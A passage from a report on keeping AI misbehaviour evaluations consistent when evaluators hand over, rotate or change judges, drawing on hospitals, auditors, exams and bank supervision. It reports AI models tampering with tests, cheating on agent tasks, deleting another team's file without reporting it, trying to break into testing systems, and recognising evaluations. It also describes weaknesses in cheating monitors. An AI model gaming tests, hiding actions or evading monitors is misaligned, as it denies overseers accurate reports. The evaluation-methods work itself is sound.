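4. He sends the records manager a dated copy of his verdicts, which nobody may alter afterwards.
5. He opens the second part of Ana's record.
6. For every disagreement he logs her judgment, his own, the one he now favors and what changed his mind.

Ben can change his verdicts at the last step, and often he should, because his first verdicts may include many false alarms and Ana may know things he doesn't. The log records his reasons. "The model could edit only a scratch copy" is a fact that another reader can check, while "Ana has seen this many times and was not worried" gives him no new information about the model. If most of his changes rest on reasons of the second kind, he has probably adopted her threshold without learning anything.

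If Ana knew of an incident like the one in which a model tried to break into UK AISI's testing systems, Ben would need to hear about it before his first run. The records manager could pass on such warnings separately, giving Ben the facts he needs to run the tests safely but not Ana's opinion of the model.

The blinding will also be imperfect. Ben has probably read the developer's system cards, and some of them may mention test-tampering. Before he starts, he could list what he has read, so that readers can judge how independent his verdicts were.

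The main drawback is the time it takes. If Ben reads 200 transcripts at fifteen minutes each and then spends another fifteen minutes on each of 40 disagreements, he needs 60 hours. That is a lot for a typical evaluation. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had access to the model for ten business days, or about 80 working hours per person. But Ben would have to read the new transcripts anyway. If half of the 200 are old, the procedure adds about 35 hours, and he can read the old ones before his access to the new model begins.

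Ben also can't follow up Ana's open questions until he has sealed his verdicts. If that takes four of his ten days, he has six left to try the model on the real tests. In a team of two, Ben's colleague could avoid this delay by reading Ana's record immediately and following up her questions, as long as they didn't discuss the transcripts with Ben until he had finished.

### What hospitals and auditors do

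The best-known evidence that a structured handover helps comes from hospitals. The I-PASS program taught trainee doctors at children's hospitals to hand over patients in a fixed order: how ill the patient is, a summary, what needs doing, and what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeated back what they had understood. A study published in 2014 found fewer medical errors and less preventable harm after the hospitals introduced the program, with no measurable increase in handover time.

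This is good evidence that missing information causes mistakes and that a simple structure can prevent some of them, but it is a weaker guide to handovers between evaluators. The researchers compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed, and the program included training and a publicity campaign alongside the fixed order. The incoming doctor also needs all the information at once, because a patient may get worse within the hour, so I-PASS offers no support for holding anything back.

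The last step transfers best. After the reconciliation, Ben could write down in his own words what Ana left open and what she thought might go wrong, and she could correct him. This works only if a departing evaluator stays reachable for a few weeks, which a contract could require.

When a listed company in the United States switches to a competing audit firm, the new auditor must question the old one before accepting the job. This requirement comes from AS 2610, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates listed companies' auditors. The questions cover the honesty of the client's management, any disagreements over accounting or audit procedures, and why the old auditor thinks the client is changing firms. The client has to give permission. If it refuses or limits the answers, the new auditor must ask why and consider what that means for taking the job.

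In AI, an incoming evaluator could ask the outgoing one whether the developer had refused any requests for access, whether they had argued with the developer over the wording of a report, and why the work was ending. The answer to the last question would help to tell a planned rotation from the quiet removal of a critic. Ana could answer all three without revealing what she thought of the model's behavior. To be safe, Ben's manager could ask the questions and keep the answers from Ben until he had sealed his verdicts.

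AS 2610 also covers the old auditor's working papers. The new firm asks the client to authorise a review of them, and the old firm ordinarily allows it but decides which papers to show. The new firm can consult these papers but must still base its opinion on its own evidence. The rule doesn't require it to form a view before reading them.

### Evidence that cannot leave with the evaluator

The hospital and audit arrangements both depend on the outgoing person being allowed to share what they know. AI evaluators often are not, even with colleagues. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see an unreleased model's output. Those researchers refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and work in a secret copy of the analysis code that only they can open. A METR employee who took over from a colleague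 would therefore need permission to read the transcripts, access to the secret copy of the code, and someone to explain which model each codename referred to.

These are sensible precautions against leaks, and they could also help with a blind review. An organisation that already controls who can open each file can give Ben access to the transcripts on Monday and to Ana's judgments a week later.

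A change of organisation is harder. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey about how the company's models were used. METR, which reviewed the report, had received some of that evidence through other collaborations with Anthropic. A new organisation reviewing the same report would have started with less evidence, however good its staff were.

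The clearest example of the problem is METR's November 2026 assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of what it saw: figures on several kinds of training, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

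METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR's team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. If another organisation took over the work and estimated 1.5, it couldn't tell whether Anthropic had slowed down, whether it was reading the same evidence differently from METR, or whether it had never seen the evidence that led METR to the higher figure. By METR's own account, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and a second reader would be most useful for that kind of evidence.

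A published report can also leave out doubts that were in the original. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public one, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private one, it added that the overall speed-up could plausibly be more than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the terms of Ana's record, this was a case nearly flagged, but a successor with only the public version would have read that the pace had not yet doubled, without learning of the doubt.

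On December 4, Anthropic refused to give the unredacted November report to a committee of the British House of Commons. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to the committee that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

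A successor evaluator would probably fare better than the committee. Anthropic presents access for evaluators as its substitute for publishing sensitive information, so it has a reason to show the next evaluator what it showed the last one. The successor would then get the evidence from Anthropic rather than from METR. But Anthropic would decide what the successor sees, and a newcomer wouldn't know what to ask for.

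A catalogue would fix much of that. The departing evaluator would list every item it relied on, with a date and a neutral title, and the successor would request each one and publish the number of refusals. METR's public table is already a partial catalogue. To check that a document hadn't changed in the meantime, the departing evaluator could keep its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Any edit to the file would change the code. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, so a developer would have little reason to object.

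November was also probably close to the worst case, because competitors would very much want to know how Anthropic is speeding up its research. Between February and March, METR had studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. Except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Transcripts of a model editing its tests should be closer to the February–March case, although they could reveal internal instructions or unreleased products.

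The spring exercise also produced something close to a full handover record. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve what non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they had no editorial control. A future contract could allow any later evaluator to read the private report under the same confidentiality terms. The developer should agree to this before the first evaluation starts, when it doesn't know whether the findings will embarrass it.

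Secrecy affects more than a single handover. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, and that companies don't yet make the kind of structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Ben faces a small version of this problem, since he could copy Ana's conclusions from her verdicts alone but couldn't work out the standard behind them.

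### What published formats preserve

A successor who doesn't receive the private record has to rely on the public one, which is often a short summary in a system card. METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 is fairly informative about its sources: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one Anthropic employee, and a few of METR's own tests, which it names. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. A successor would learn more from seeing both the first draft and the final text, because the differences would show what Anthropic wanted to change and what METR was willing to accept.

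*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a standard form, a short card that developers can fill in quickly when they release a model. It lists the abilities and safety features they tested, the benchmarks, the scoring methods and the scores. In the sample card for OLMo 2, an open model, the safety section is a single score of 80.6, with a footnote explaining that it combines six sets of tests. That might help someone choose between models, but it wouldn't show Ben which of the six had got worse or what the developer had counted as unsafe.

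In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed system that traces each score to the exact test and scoring rule. They applied it to about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the system checks for.

Those gaps would matter a great deal after a rotation. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was usually no second result to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. If a new evaluator's score differs from its predecessor's by that much, the change of evaluator alone might explain the difference, but nobody can check this without the settings.

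Even a complete Evaluation Card would leave out some of what Ben needs. Reuel and colleagues include only items likely to appear in published material, to spare evaluators extra work. They leave decisions made along the way, such as pilot runs and changes during testing, to other records. Ana's exception for admitted edits was one such decision.

Government institutes have come closer to asking for such decisions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises outside evaluators to keep scoring criteria, rubrics and graders the same whenever they compare models. It also advises evaluators who refine a test as they go to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. If Ana's team had followed this advice, they would have recorded the exception's date, the reason for it and the number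 of cases it removed. But the guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do, and it excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as tampering with tests. Evaluators could apply the same rule to tests for misbehavior without waiting for the network to extend it.

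## How can fixed reference cases keep judgments comparable?

Suppose Team A flags 30% of the old model's transcripts for misbehavior, then Team B takes over and flags 20% of the new model's. The developer can't conclude from these percentages alone that misbehavior has fallen by a third, because Team B may be more lenient than Team A.

Reference cases can help keep judgments comparable. A reference case is a preserved transcript, test or model that different reviewers judge, which makes it possible to compare their standards.

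### Two changes at once

The problem is easiest to see in log-odds. If p is the chance of a flag, the odds are p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, 30% has −0.85 and 20% has −1.39. In the simplest model of reviewing:

Log-odds of a flag = badness of the model − threshold of the reviewers

For Team A, badness(old) − threshold(A) = −0.85. For Team B, badness(new) − threshold(B) = −1.39. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

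Change in badness − change in threshold = −0.54

This is one equation with two unknowns. The model may have improved by 0.54 while the teams are equally strict, or the model may not have changed and Team B's threshold is 0.54 higher. The new model could even be worse, if Team B is lenient enough to hide the decline. Reading more transcripts would make the −0.54 more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

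Examiners also need to compare marks when different people mark different candidates. Many use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre set out in 1989. It includes a separate term for each thing that affects a mark, such as the candidate's ability, the question's difficulty and the marker's severity. For AI, the terms could be the model's tendency to misbehave, how strongly a scenario prompts misbehaviour, and the reviewer's threshold for judging that a model has misbehaved.

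The Rasch model can separate these terms only if the judgments overlap. Two markers needn't have read the same scripts as long as each shares some with a third. But if the old reviewers saw only the old model and the new reviewers saw only the new one, nothing connects the two halves of the data. To get an answer, a statistician then has to assume something, usually that the two groups are equally strict on average.

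### Fifty shared transcripts

Suppose both teams also read the same 50 transcripts. Team A flags 30 and Team B flags 20. The transcripts are identical, so the gap must come from the reviewers. The log-odds are 0.405 for Team A (60%) and −0.405 for Team B (40%), so Team B's threshold is higher by 0.81.

Team B flagged 20% of the new model's transcripts, which is −1.39 in log-odds. Adding 0.81 gives −0.58, so Team A would have flagged about 36% of them. Team A flagged 30% of the old model's transcripts, so the new model did worse than the old one, although it looked better before the adjustment.

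Fifty transcripts are too few to be sure of that, though. Counting only the error in the shift, the 95% range for the 36% is about 20% to 56%. With 200 shared transcripts and the same proportions, the range is about 27% to 46%, which still includes the old model's 30%.

These ranges are too wide because they treat the teams' verdicts as if they came from separate sets of transcripts. If the 20 transcripts that Team B flagged were all among Team A's 30, the range with 50 shared transcripts would shrink to about 26% to 47%. To rule out 30%, the teams would need to share somewhere between 150 and 430 transcripts, depending on how much their flags overlap. At fifteen minutes each, 430 transcripts would take one reviewer about 108 hours. Small human teams can therefore expect to detect large differences in standards but not subtle ones.

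The calculation also assumes that Team B is more lenient by the same 0.81 about everything, which could easily be false. Suppose the 50 shared transcripts are mostly borderline cases, but a fifth of the new model's transcripts contain blatant cheating and the rest clearly contain none. Both teams would then flag 20% of the new model's transcripts, and the corrected figure of 36% would be much too high. Team B might also be lenient about tampering and strict about deception, in which case one number can't describe the difference between the teams.

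The shared transcripts should be about as ambiguous as the new model's and contain the same kinds of misbehavior, with enough examples of each kind to estimate separate shifts. Better still, Team A could judge a sample of the new model's transcripts before leaving, so that nobody has to assume that a shift measured on old transcripts applies to new ones.

The correction converts Team B's figure to Team A's standard, whether or not that standard was good. If Team A had grown lenient over five model generations, the converted figure would be lenient too. The records should therefore include Team A's original verdicts on the reference transcripts, with their dates. Evaluators could then compare Team B's verdicts with those from Team A's first year and convert the figure to that year's standard.

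### Surveys, exams and democracy

Survey researchers developed a version of this method for people who use the same words differently. In a 2004 paper, Gary King and colleagues discussed a survey that asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico held competitive elections and China did not. Respondents also rated several fictional people on the same scale, and a large share of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below the fictional person with the least say. After the researchers corrected for differences in how respondents used the scale, the Mexicans ranked higher.

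These short descriptions are called anchoring vignettes, and they depend on two assumptions. Everyone must understand the vignette in the same way, and each person must apply the same standard to the vignette as to the real question. The second assumption is more worrying for AI evaluation, because a reviewer who knows that a transcript is a calibration exercise may read it much more carefully than the 140th transcript of a working week. This is another reason to mix unmarked old transcripts in with the new ones.

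School testing has an even closer equivalent in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a recurring test of American schoolchildren. When the test reuses a written question, its current markers also score a sample of answers from an earlier year. If their marks differ from the original ones, supervisors can retrain them before they continue. This is more useful than a correction at the end because the markers can still change how they score. Team B could likewise read its reference transcripts in the first week and discuss where its judgments differ from the earlier ones before it reviews the new model.

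A dispute about democracy shows how hard it is to diagnose drift without such a check. Expert ratings from projects such as Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) indicate that democracy has declined around the world in recent years. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at measures that require less judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline. They suggested that the experts might have become harsher, perhaps because there was so much talk of democratic decline.

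Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom work on V-Dem, replied that the objective measures miss much of what matters, since a leader can keep holding elections while making them steadily less fair. They also found little sign in V-Dem's data that the experts' standards had drifted.

AI evaluators could have the same argument. Suppose the count of overwritten test files stays flat for three model generations while reviewers report more and more deception. The reviewers may have become harsher, or the models may have moved to subtler misconduct that doesn't involve overwriting test files. A hidden retest on old transcripts, like the one proposed for Ana, would help distinguish between these explanations.

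### What to keep

Preserved transcripts are only one kind of reference case, and each kind answers a different question.

| What is kept | What it is good for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Comparing reviewers, because the conduct is identical | They contain nothing about the new model |
| Test scenarios | Comparing models, because the temptation is identical | Someone still has to judge what each model did |
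| Old models | Applying a new test to earlier generations | Evaluators need access and working software |

An evaluator who has only an old model's transcripts will eventually be unable to compare it with a new model. Suppose Team B invents a much better test for deception and finds deception in 15% of the new model's runs. Team B can't tell from the old transcripts whether this is an increase, because nobody gave the old model this test. The team has to run the test on the old model, so someone must have kept that model.

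In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of every model it has released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. That makes retesting possible, but Anthropic didn't promise to let outside evaluators run the stored models. To reproduce an old agent's behavior, an evaluator may also need its instructions, tools, safeguards and the settings that controlled how long it could reason. Developers and evaluators would have to archive these on the day of release, when they are easy to collect.

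The security company Gray Swan already uses fixed scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes each new model's results on a set of private tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

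*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The two Claude models cheated at the same average rate, 4.1%, on the same 25 scenarios, so a board could conclude that Anthropic's models were getting neither better nor worse on average. But the two models could have cheated in quite different scenarios, since a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between them and GPT-6.2 Astra could also come largely from a single scenario. An evaluator who inherited these tests would therefore want the results for each scenario as well as the average.

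Gray Swan has published cheating rates for 20 of the 78 models in its tracker. If the older models are still available, it could run the same scenarios on them and extend the record backwards.

Some tests also remove much of the reviewer's judgment. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in programming tasks so that software can detect whether a model took them. Replacing one evaluation team with another wouldn't change the count. However, the software won't necessarily detect shortcuts that a model finds on its own, and it can't determine whether a written summary is misleading. The method therefore suits overt cheating, where reviewers' standards were probably fairly stable anyway, and people still have to judge the borderline cases.

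A compromise is to fix the scenario almost up to the moment of misconduct. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gives each model the same record of an agent's work, cut off just before a risky decision, and has it produce the next step. The answers are easy to compare because every model faces the same choice with the same history. Shang and colleagues built 1,249 such cases from 157 records and gave them to 20 models. Because the method measures only a single decision, it can't show whether a model would have got into that situation by itself or compounded the mistake later.

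### Eight models and two panels

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used the same prompts to test two generations of models but changed the raters. The 726 prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, and half of them included images. In the first round, 17 people rated the answers of four models from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). In the second, 12 people rated the answers of those models' successors. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer.

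The table gives the share of ratings in each group, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Older and newer model | Rated at least mildly harmful | Rated at least moderately harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19.2%, 26.6% | 15.2%, 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7%, 19.1% | 5.7%, 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62.4%, 54.9% | 53.4%, 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 38.6%, 33.9% | 30.9%, 26.9% |

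Ford and colleagues conclude that the GPT and Claude models became more vulnerable, while the Pixtral and Qwen models improved slightly. But each panel rated only its own generation, so the two panels had no answers in common, unlike Team A and Team B, which shared 50 transcripts. Apparently no one served on both panels either, since the paper's statistics count 29 participants, the sum of the panels' 17 and 12.

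The statistical analysis allows for differences between individual raters, and the uncertainty it reports reflects the missing link between rounds. Comparisons between models in the same round have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.06 in log-odds, compared with about 0.24 for comparisons across rounds. We would expect most of that increase from the raters alone. Their severity varied with a standard deviation of 0.60, so two random panels of 17 and 12 such raters would differ by chance with a standard error of about 0.23.

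That calculation treats both panels as random draws from one pool, so it doesn't account for a change that affected the whole second panel, such as a different briefing or a year of news stories about chatbots. If the second panel was stricter by 0.69 in log-odds, Claude did not get worse on the broader measure, and the other three families all improved.

The increase for GPT is especially doubtful. It comes entirely from answers rated "mildly harmful", which rose from 4.0% to 13.9% of ratings, while the share rated moderately harmful or worse fell. Ford and colleagues report that raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was mildly harmful or not harmful, so a slightly stricter panel would have the most effect there. Claude's increase is harder to dismiss because it appears on both measures.

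Some of the findings hold even if one panel was consistently stricter than the other. A stricter panel would have raised all four families' figures, so it can't explain why Claude's rose while Pixtral's fell. It also can't explain why GPT-5 gave harmful answers to far more of the prompts with images than GPT-4o did (27%, up from 9%) but to slightly fewer of the text-only prompts (26%, down from 30%). The study is therefore better evidence about how the models changed relative to each other than about whether any one of them became less safe.

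A change in raters could also explain why standard refusals, such as "I can't help with that", made up 62.8% of GPT-4o's ratings but only 0.4% of GPT-5's. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 to explain itself instead of refusing flatly, or the second panel may have used the label more narrowly. The second panel still used the label, since standard refusals rose from 31% to 40% of Qwen's ratings.

The study could have fixed this by having each of the 12 new raters also judge 200 answers from the first round. This would have added only 2,400 ratings, increasing the second round's total by about 7%.

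### How reference cases wear out

A reference case is useful only while it measures the same thing, and models, developers and reviewers can all spoil it.

Scenarios may leak into training. Efroni released all the tasks and records of what the models did, so other researchers can check the work, but a later model may learn from the same files which shortcuts have traps. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) propose that a trusted organisation hold the test data and use it to test each product developers submit. The organisation would publish only overall findings, so developers would have to fix the general problem rather than simply train on the answers. Chadda and colleagues demonstrated this with software that finds names in text, where the developer hands over the whole system. An outsider testing a leading AI model usually has to send the prompts to the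 developer's computers, so secrecy also depends on the developer agreeing not to keep them.

Models can also find leaked answers during a test. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. Cutting off internet access prevents some of this but makes the scenario less realistic.

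Evaluators can check for a leak by writing new scenarios of the same kind and giving both sets to the new model. If it tampers in 2% of the old scenarios and 9% of the new ones, the old set may have leaked, or the new set may be more tempting. Testing a preserved old model that predates the leak can distinguish these explanations. If the old model tampers equally often in both sets, they are equally tempting, and the new model's lower rate on the old set suggests a leak.

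Models can recognise a scenario as a test even if they have never seen it before. If the old model took a scenario for real work and the new one doesn't, the scenario no longer measures the same thing, even though its wording hasn't changed. Evaluators can ask each model whether a scenario looks real and report the answer beside its misbehavior rate, though a model may not disclose its suspicions. They can also fix the details that give a scenario away, as Apollo did when it corrected implausible file sizes. They should then run the old model again, because its earlier result came from a different version of the test.

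Developers can make a test less reliable just by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose ten training checkpoints all tamper with tests in exactly 5% of runs, and the developer gives each one 100 tasks and releases the checkpoint with the lowest count. By luck alone, that checkpoint will show tampering in only about 2% of its runs on average. Its true rate is still 5%, so the result is too low even though nobody cheated.

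The remedy is to reserve some scenarios that aren't used to choose or improve the model, and to run them once, at the end. If the model fails and the developer trains it further, those scenarios have become part of the selection process. Chadda and colleagues quote a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which advises locking away "a completely new test set" in that situation. An external evaluator is a good choice to hold the reserved scenarios, because the developer can't consult them before the final test.

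Other cases become too easy. If every new model cheats in fewer than 1% of runs, a test needs an enormous number of runs to rank them. Similarly, shared transcripts that both teams flag or both clear add almost nothing to an estimate of the shift between the teams' judgments, so a set of only blatant cheating and spotless work would make any two teams appear to judge alike.

Evaluators then need harder cases, but replacing the whole set would break the comparison with earlier judgments. They can instead run the old and new sets side by side on at least one model generation. Gray Swan will presumably have to do something similar, since its test for hidden malicious instructions is already at version 2.0. Each handover adds error. If each one rests on 200 shared transcripts, as in the cautious calculation above, four successive handovers leave as much uncertainty about the first team's standard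 as a single handover resting on 50. A few of the original cases should therefore stay in the set permanently, so that the newest team can compare its judgments directly with the first team's.

New cases can come from people trying to get past models' safeguards. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 157,308 succeeded. That 2.8% success rate isn't comparable with another competition's, since the attackers and the models both change. But successful attacks can become fixed tests for the next generation of models.

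Finally, reviewers may memorise the answers. If Team B recognises transcript 17 as the well-known case with the deleted log, its verdict doesn't measure its current threshold. If 200 transcripts are drawn at random from a bank of 600 for each model generation, a returning reviewer would see only about 67 from the previous draw. The records manager should also change the names and file paths in each copy. Memorable transcripts should go into training material instead of the bank.

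### Can an automated judge hold the standard?

Many evaluators already use an AI model to read transcripts. A judge model can read far more than a person can, and it doesn't get tired or bored when the same problems, such as test-tampering, recur across model generations. This helps it apply a fixed standard, but replacing the judge model can change that standard.

UK AISI revised its automated monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. The institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST describes its own figures on cheating as detections by its "current transcript analysis tool", not as an absolute claim about any model. If next year's tool catches twice as much cheating, the reported rate could double with no change in the models.

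*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of replacing an evaluator. Three people and an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 209 recordings of customer-service voice agents on eight qualities. The researchers then gave the same recordings and instructions to two other Gemini models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the recordings about as well as the original judge but gave much lower scores. On a five-point scale, it rated audio clarity 1.52 points below the human average. It came within one point of that average on only 34.9% of recordings, compared with 89.0% for the original judge. In terms of the equation above, the threshold moved while the ordering stayed much the same. The evidence about ordering is weak because even the human raters barely agreed on which calls were better. But the shift in threshold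 is large, and checking rankings alone would have missed it. Sayyad and colleagues recommend comparing absolute scores again after any change of judge.

Replacing a judge affects verdicts less when the judge is part of a panel than when it works alone. Shang and colleagues used one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges and took the majority verdict. Because they worried that a judge might favor models from its own company, they replaced that company's judge with one from DeepSeek for four of the models they tested. The share of actions judged safe changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. The majority vote explains much of this stability, since replacing one judge can change a verdict only when the other two disagree.

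Stable verdicts can still be wrong. A larger panel of five judges matched the human verdict on whether an action was safe in 66 of 84 cases (78.6%). When all five judges agreed, they matched it 97.4% of the time. An evaluator could therefore accept unanimous verdicts and send split ones to human reviewers. Those reviewers would still need shared transcripts of their own, because their thresholds matter most in ambiguous cases.

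An evaluator can keep an old judge model indefinitely if its weights are public, because the evaluator can store a copy. A judge available only online can disappear when the company that offers it retires it. An old judge also becomes a poor judge of newer models. A model from 2025 may not detect how a model from 2027 is cheating, and it would then record the cheating as an improvement.

Automated judges have a great advantage here because a new judge model can reread five generations of transcripts, which no human team will do every time a reviewer leaves. Sayyad and colleagues estimate that three people would need about 35 hours in total to rate 100 calls, whereas the automated judges cost a few dollars. An evaluator that has kept its transcripts can run the new judge on all of them and recalculate every past rate by one standard, without having to estimate a shift. It should publish the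 old figures beside the new ones, because a reader could otherwise mistake a change of judge for a correction of errors.

Rescoring makes the generations comparable with each other, but the new judge could still be wrong about all of them. To check that, the evaluator needs transcripts that people have labeled, including some with the newest kinds of misbehavior. The labeled set also needs more than cheating that someone has already caught, which is roughly what UK AISI used to estimate how much its monitor missed. Such a set would omit any kind of cheating that both the monitor and the human readers overlooked, so people should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge has cleared.

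## Who should rotate, and how often?

Reference cases can show how far a new team's standards differ from the old team's, but not when the old team should leave. Charnock and colleagues give the fullest answer for AI, though only in a few paragraphs. They suggest that evaluators could rotate "between successive reviews". This would make reviewers less likely to go easy on people they know well and reduce the risk of capture, in which overseers come to serve the company they oversee. However, new people must learn the developer's systems, and the evaluators need enough staff to send someone else.

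This suggestion fits awkwardly with Charnock and colleagues' main recommendation, that embedded assessment be continuous because a developer's models, safeguards and permissions change so quickly that a periodic review soon goes out of date. Continuous assessment has no breaks between reviews when reviewers could rotate, so someone would have to choose the handover dates. They also want a detailed public report at least every quarter, and the days after one would be a sensible time to change reviewers.

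Charnock and colleagues' reasons for continuous assessment also count against frequent rotation. Evaluators who stay get to know the systems, can start on an incident immediately, and can check months later whether the developer's fixes still work. Charnock and colleagues accept that working closely with a developer for a long time could weaken evaluators' independence. They suggest that an organisation with too few evaluators to rotate could have colleagues who aren't embedded review the findings periodically.

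### Colleagues outside the building

A colleague who doesn't work alongside the developer's engineers has fewer friendships to protect. METR already has staff who review Anthropic from outside. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, without the access that METR's embedded team has.

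But outside colleagues would do little to correct a flagging threshold that the whole organisation shares. Suppose an embedded team reads 100 transcripts, 20 of which meet the written definition of tampering. The organisation's unwritten exception for edits the model admits to removes 8 of the 20. The embedded team has also grown friendly with the developer and overlooks another 4, so it reports 8.

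A colleague who reads only the report sees 8 cases and has no reason to object. A colleague who reads all 100 transcripts finds 12, because she has learned the same unwritten exception. A competent reviewer from another organisation who applies the written definition finds all 20. Reading the transcripts therefore corrects for the friendships but not for the exception.

Charnock and colleagues propose reviewing "findings", which sounds closer to reading the report. The substitute would work better if the colleague also read a random sample of transcripts that the embedded team had cleared, though the developer might require her to read them on site. Senior staff may be especially poor at spotting a shared exception. Beth Barnes, one of the three reviewers of the Anthropic report, founded METR, and a founder is badly placed to notice a standard that her staff may have learned from her.

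An organisation could test for this problem by giving the same transcripts to its embedded team, to a colleague who is not embedded, and to another organisation. If the colleague flags more real cases than the embedded team, working inside the developer has probably affected the team. If the two agree but the other organisation catches real cases they missed, the threshold for flagging a case has probably risen across the whole of the first organisation.

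### Nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. To keep inspectors objective, it has long limited each one to seven years at the same plant. With two at a plant, the commission can replace one while the other stays. Specialists from its regional offices also inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection.

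In banking, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The OCC and the Federal Reserve require rotation every five years, according to *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, does not require it for certain case managers, who coordinate its supervision of individual banks.

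The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wants the FDIC to change this. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June 8 letter to the FDIC's chairman, repeats a recommendation from 2024. The failures of several American banks in 2023 had raised doubts about whether supervisors made banks fix known problems promptly. GAO argued in 2024 that case managers who stay with one bank for long periods "risk developing close relationships with institution management", as quoted by Banking Dive.

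The GAO is mainly concerned with decisions to escalate, meaning to take stronger action when a bank leaves a problem unfixed, so its recommendation covers the officials with a large say in those decisions. The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is the team lead. However, the GAO bases its argument on risk, and its letter contains no measurement of how much more lenient a case manager becomes with each year at the same bank.

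Handover is also easier in these professions. A bank examiner's files belong to the agency, so a successor can read them all. If Transluce took over from Apollo at OpenAI, it would have no right to see Apollo's files. Nuclear and bank supervision are therefore good precedents for moving individuals within an organisation, but weaker ones for replacing the organisation itself, as European rules require many companies to do with their financial auditors.

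### When bank supervisors took turns

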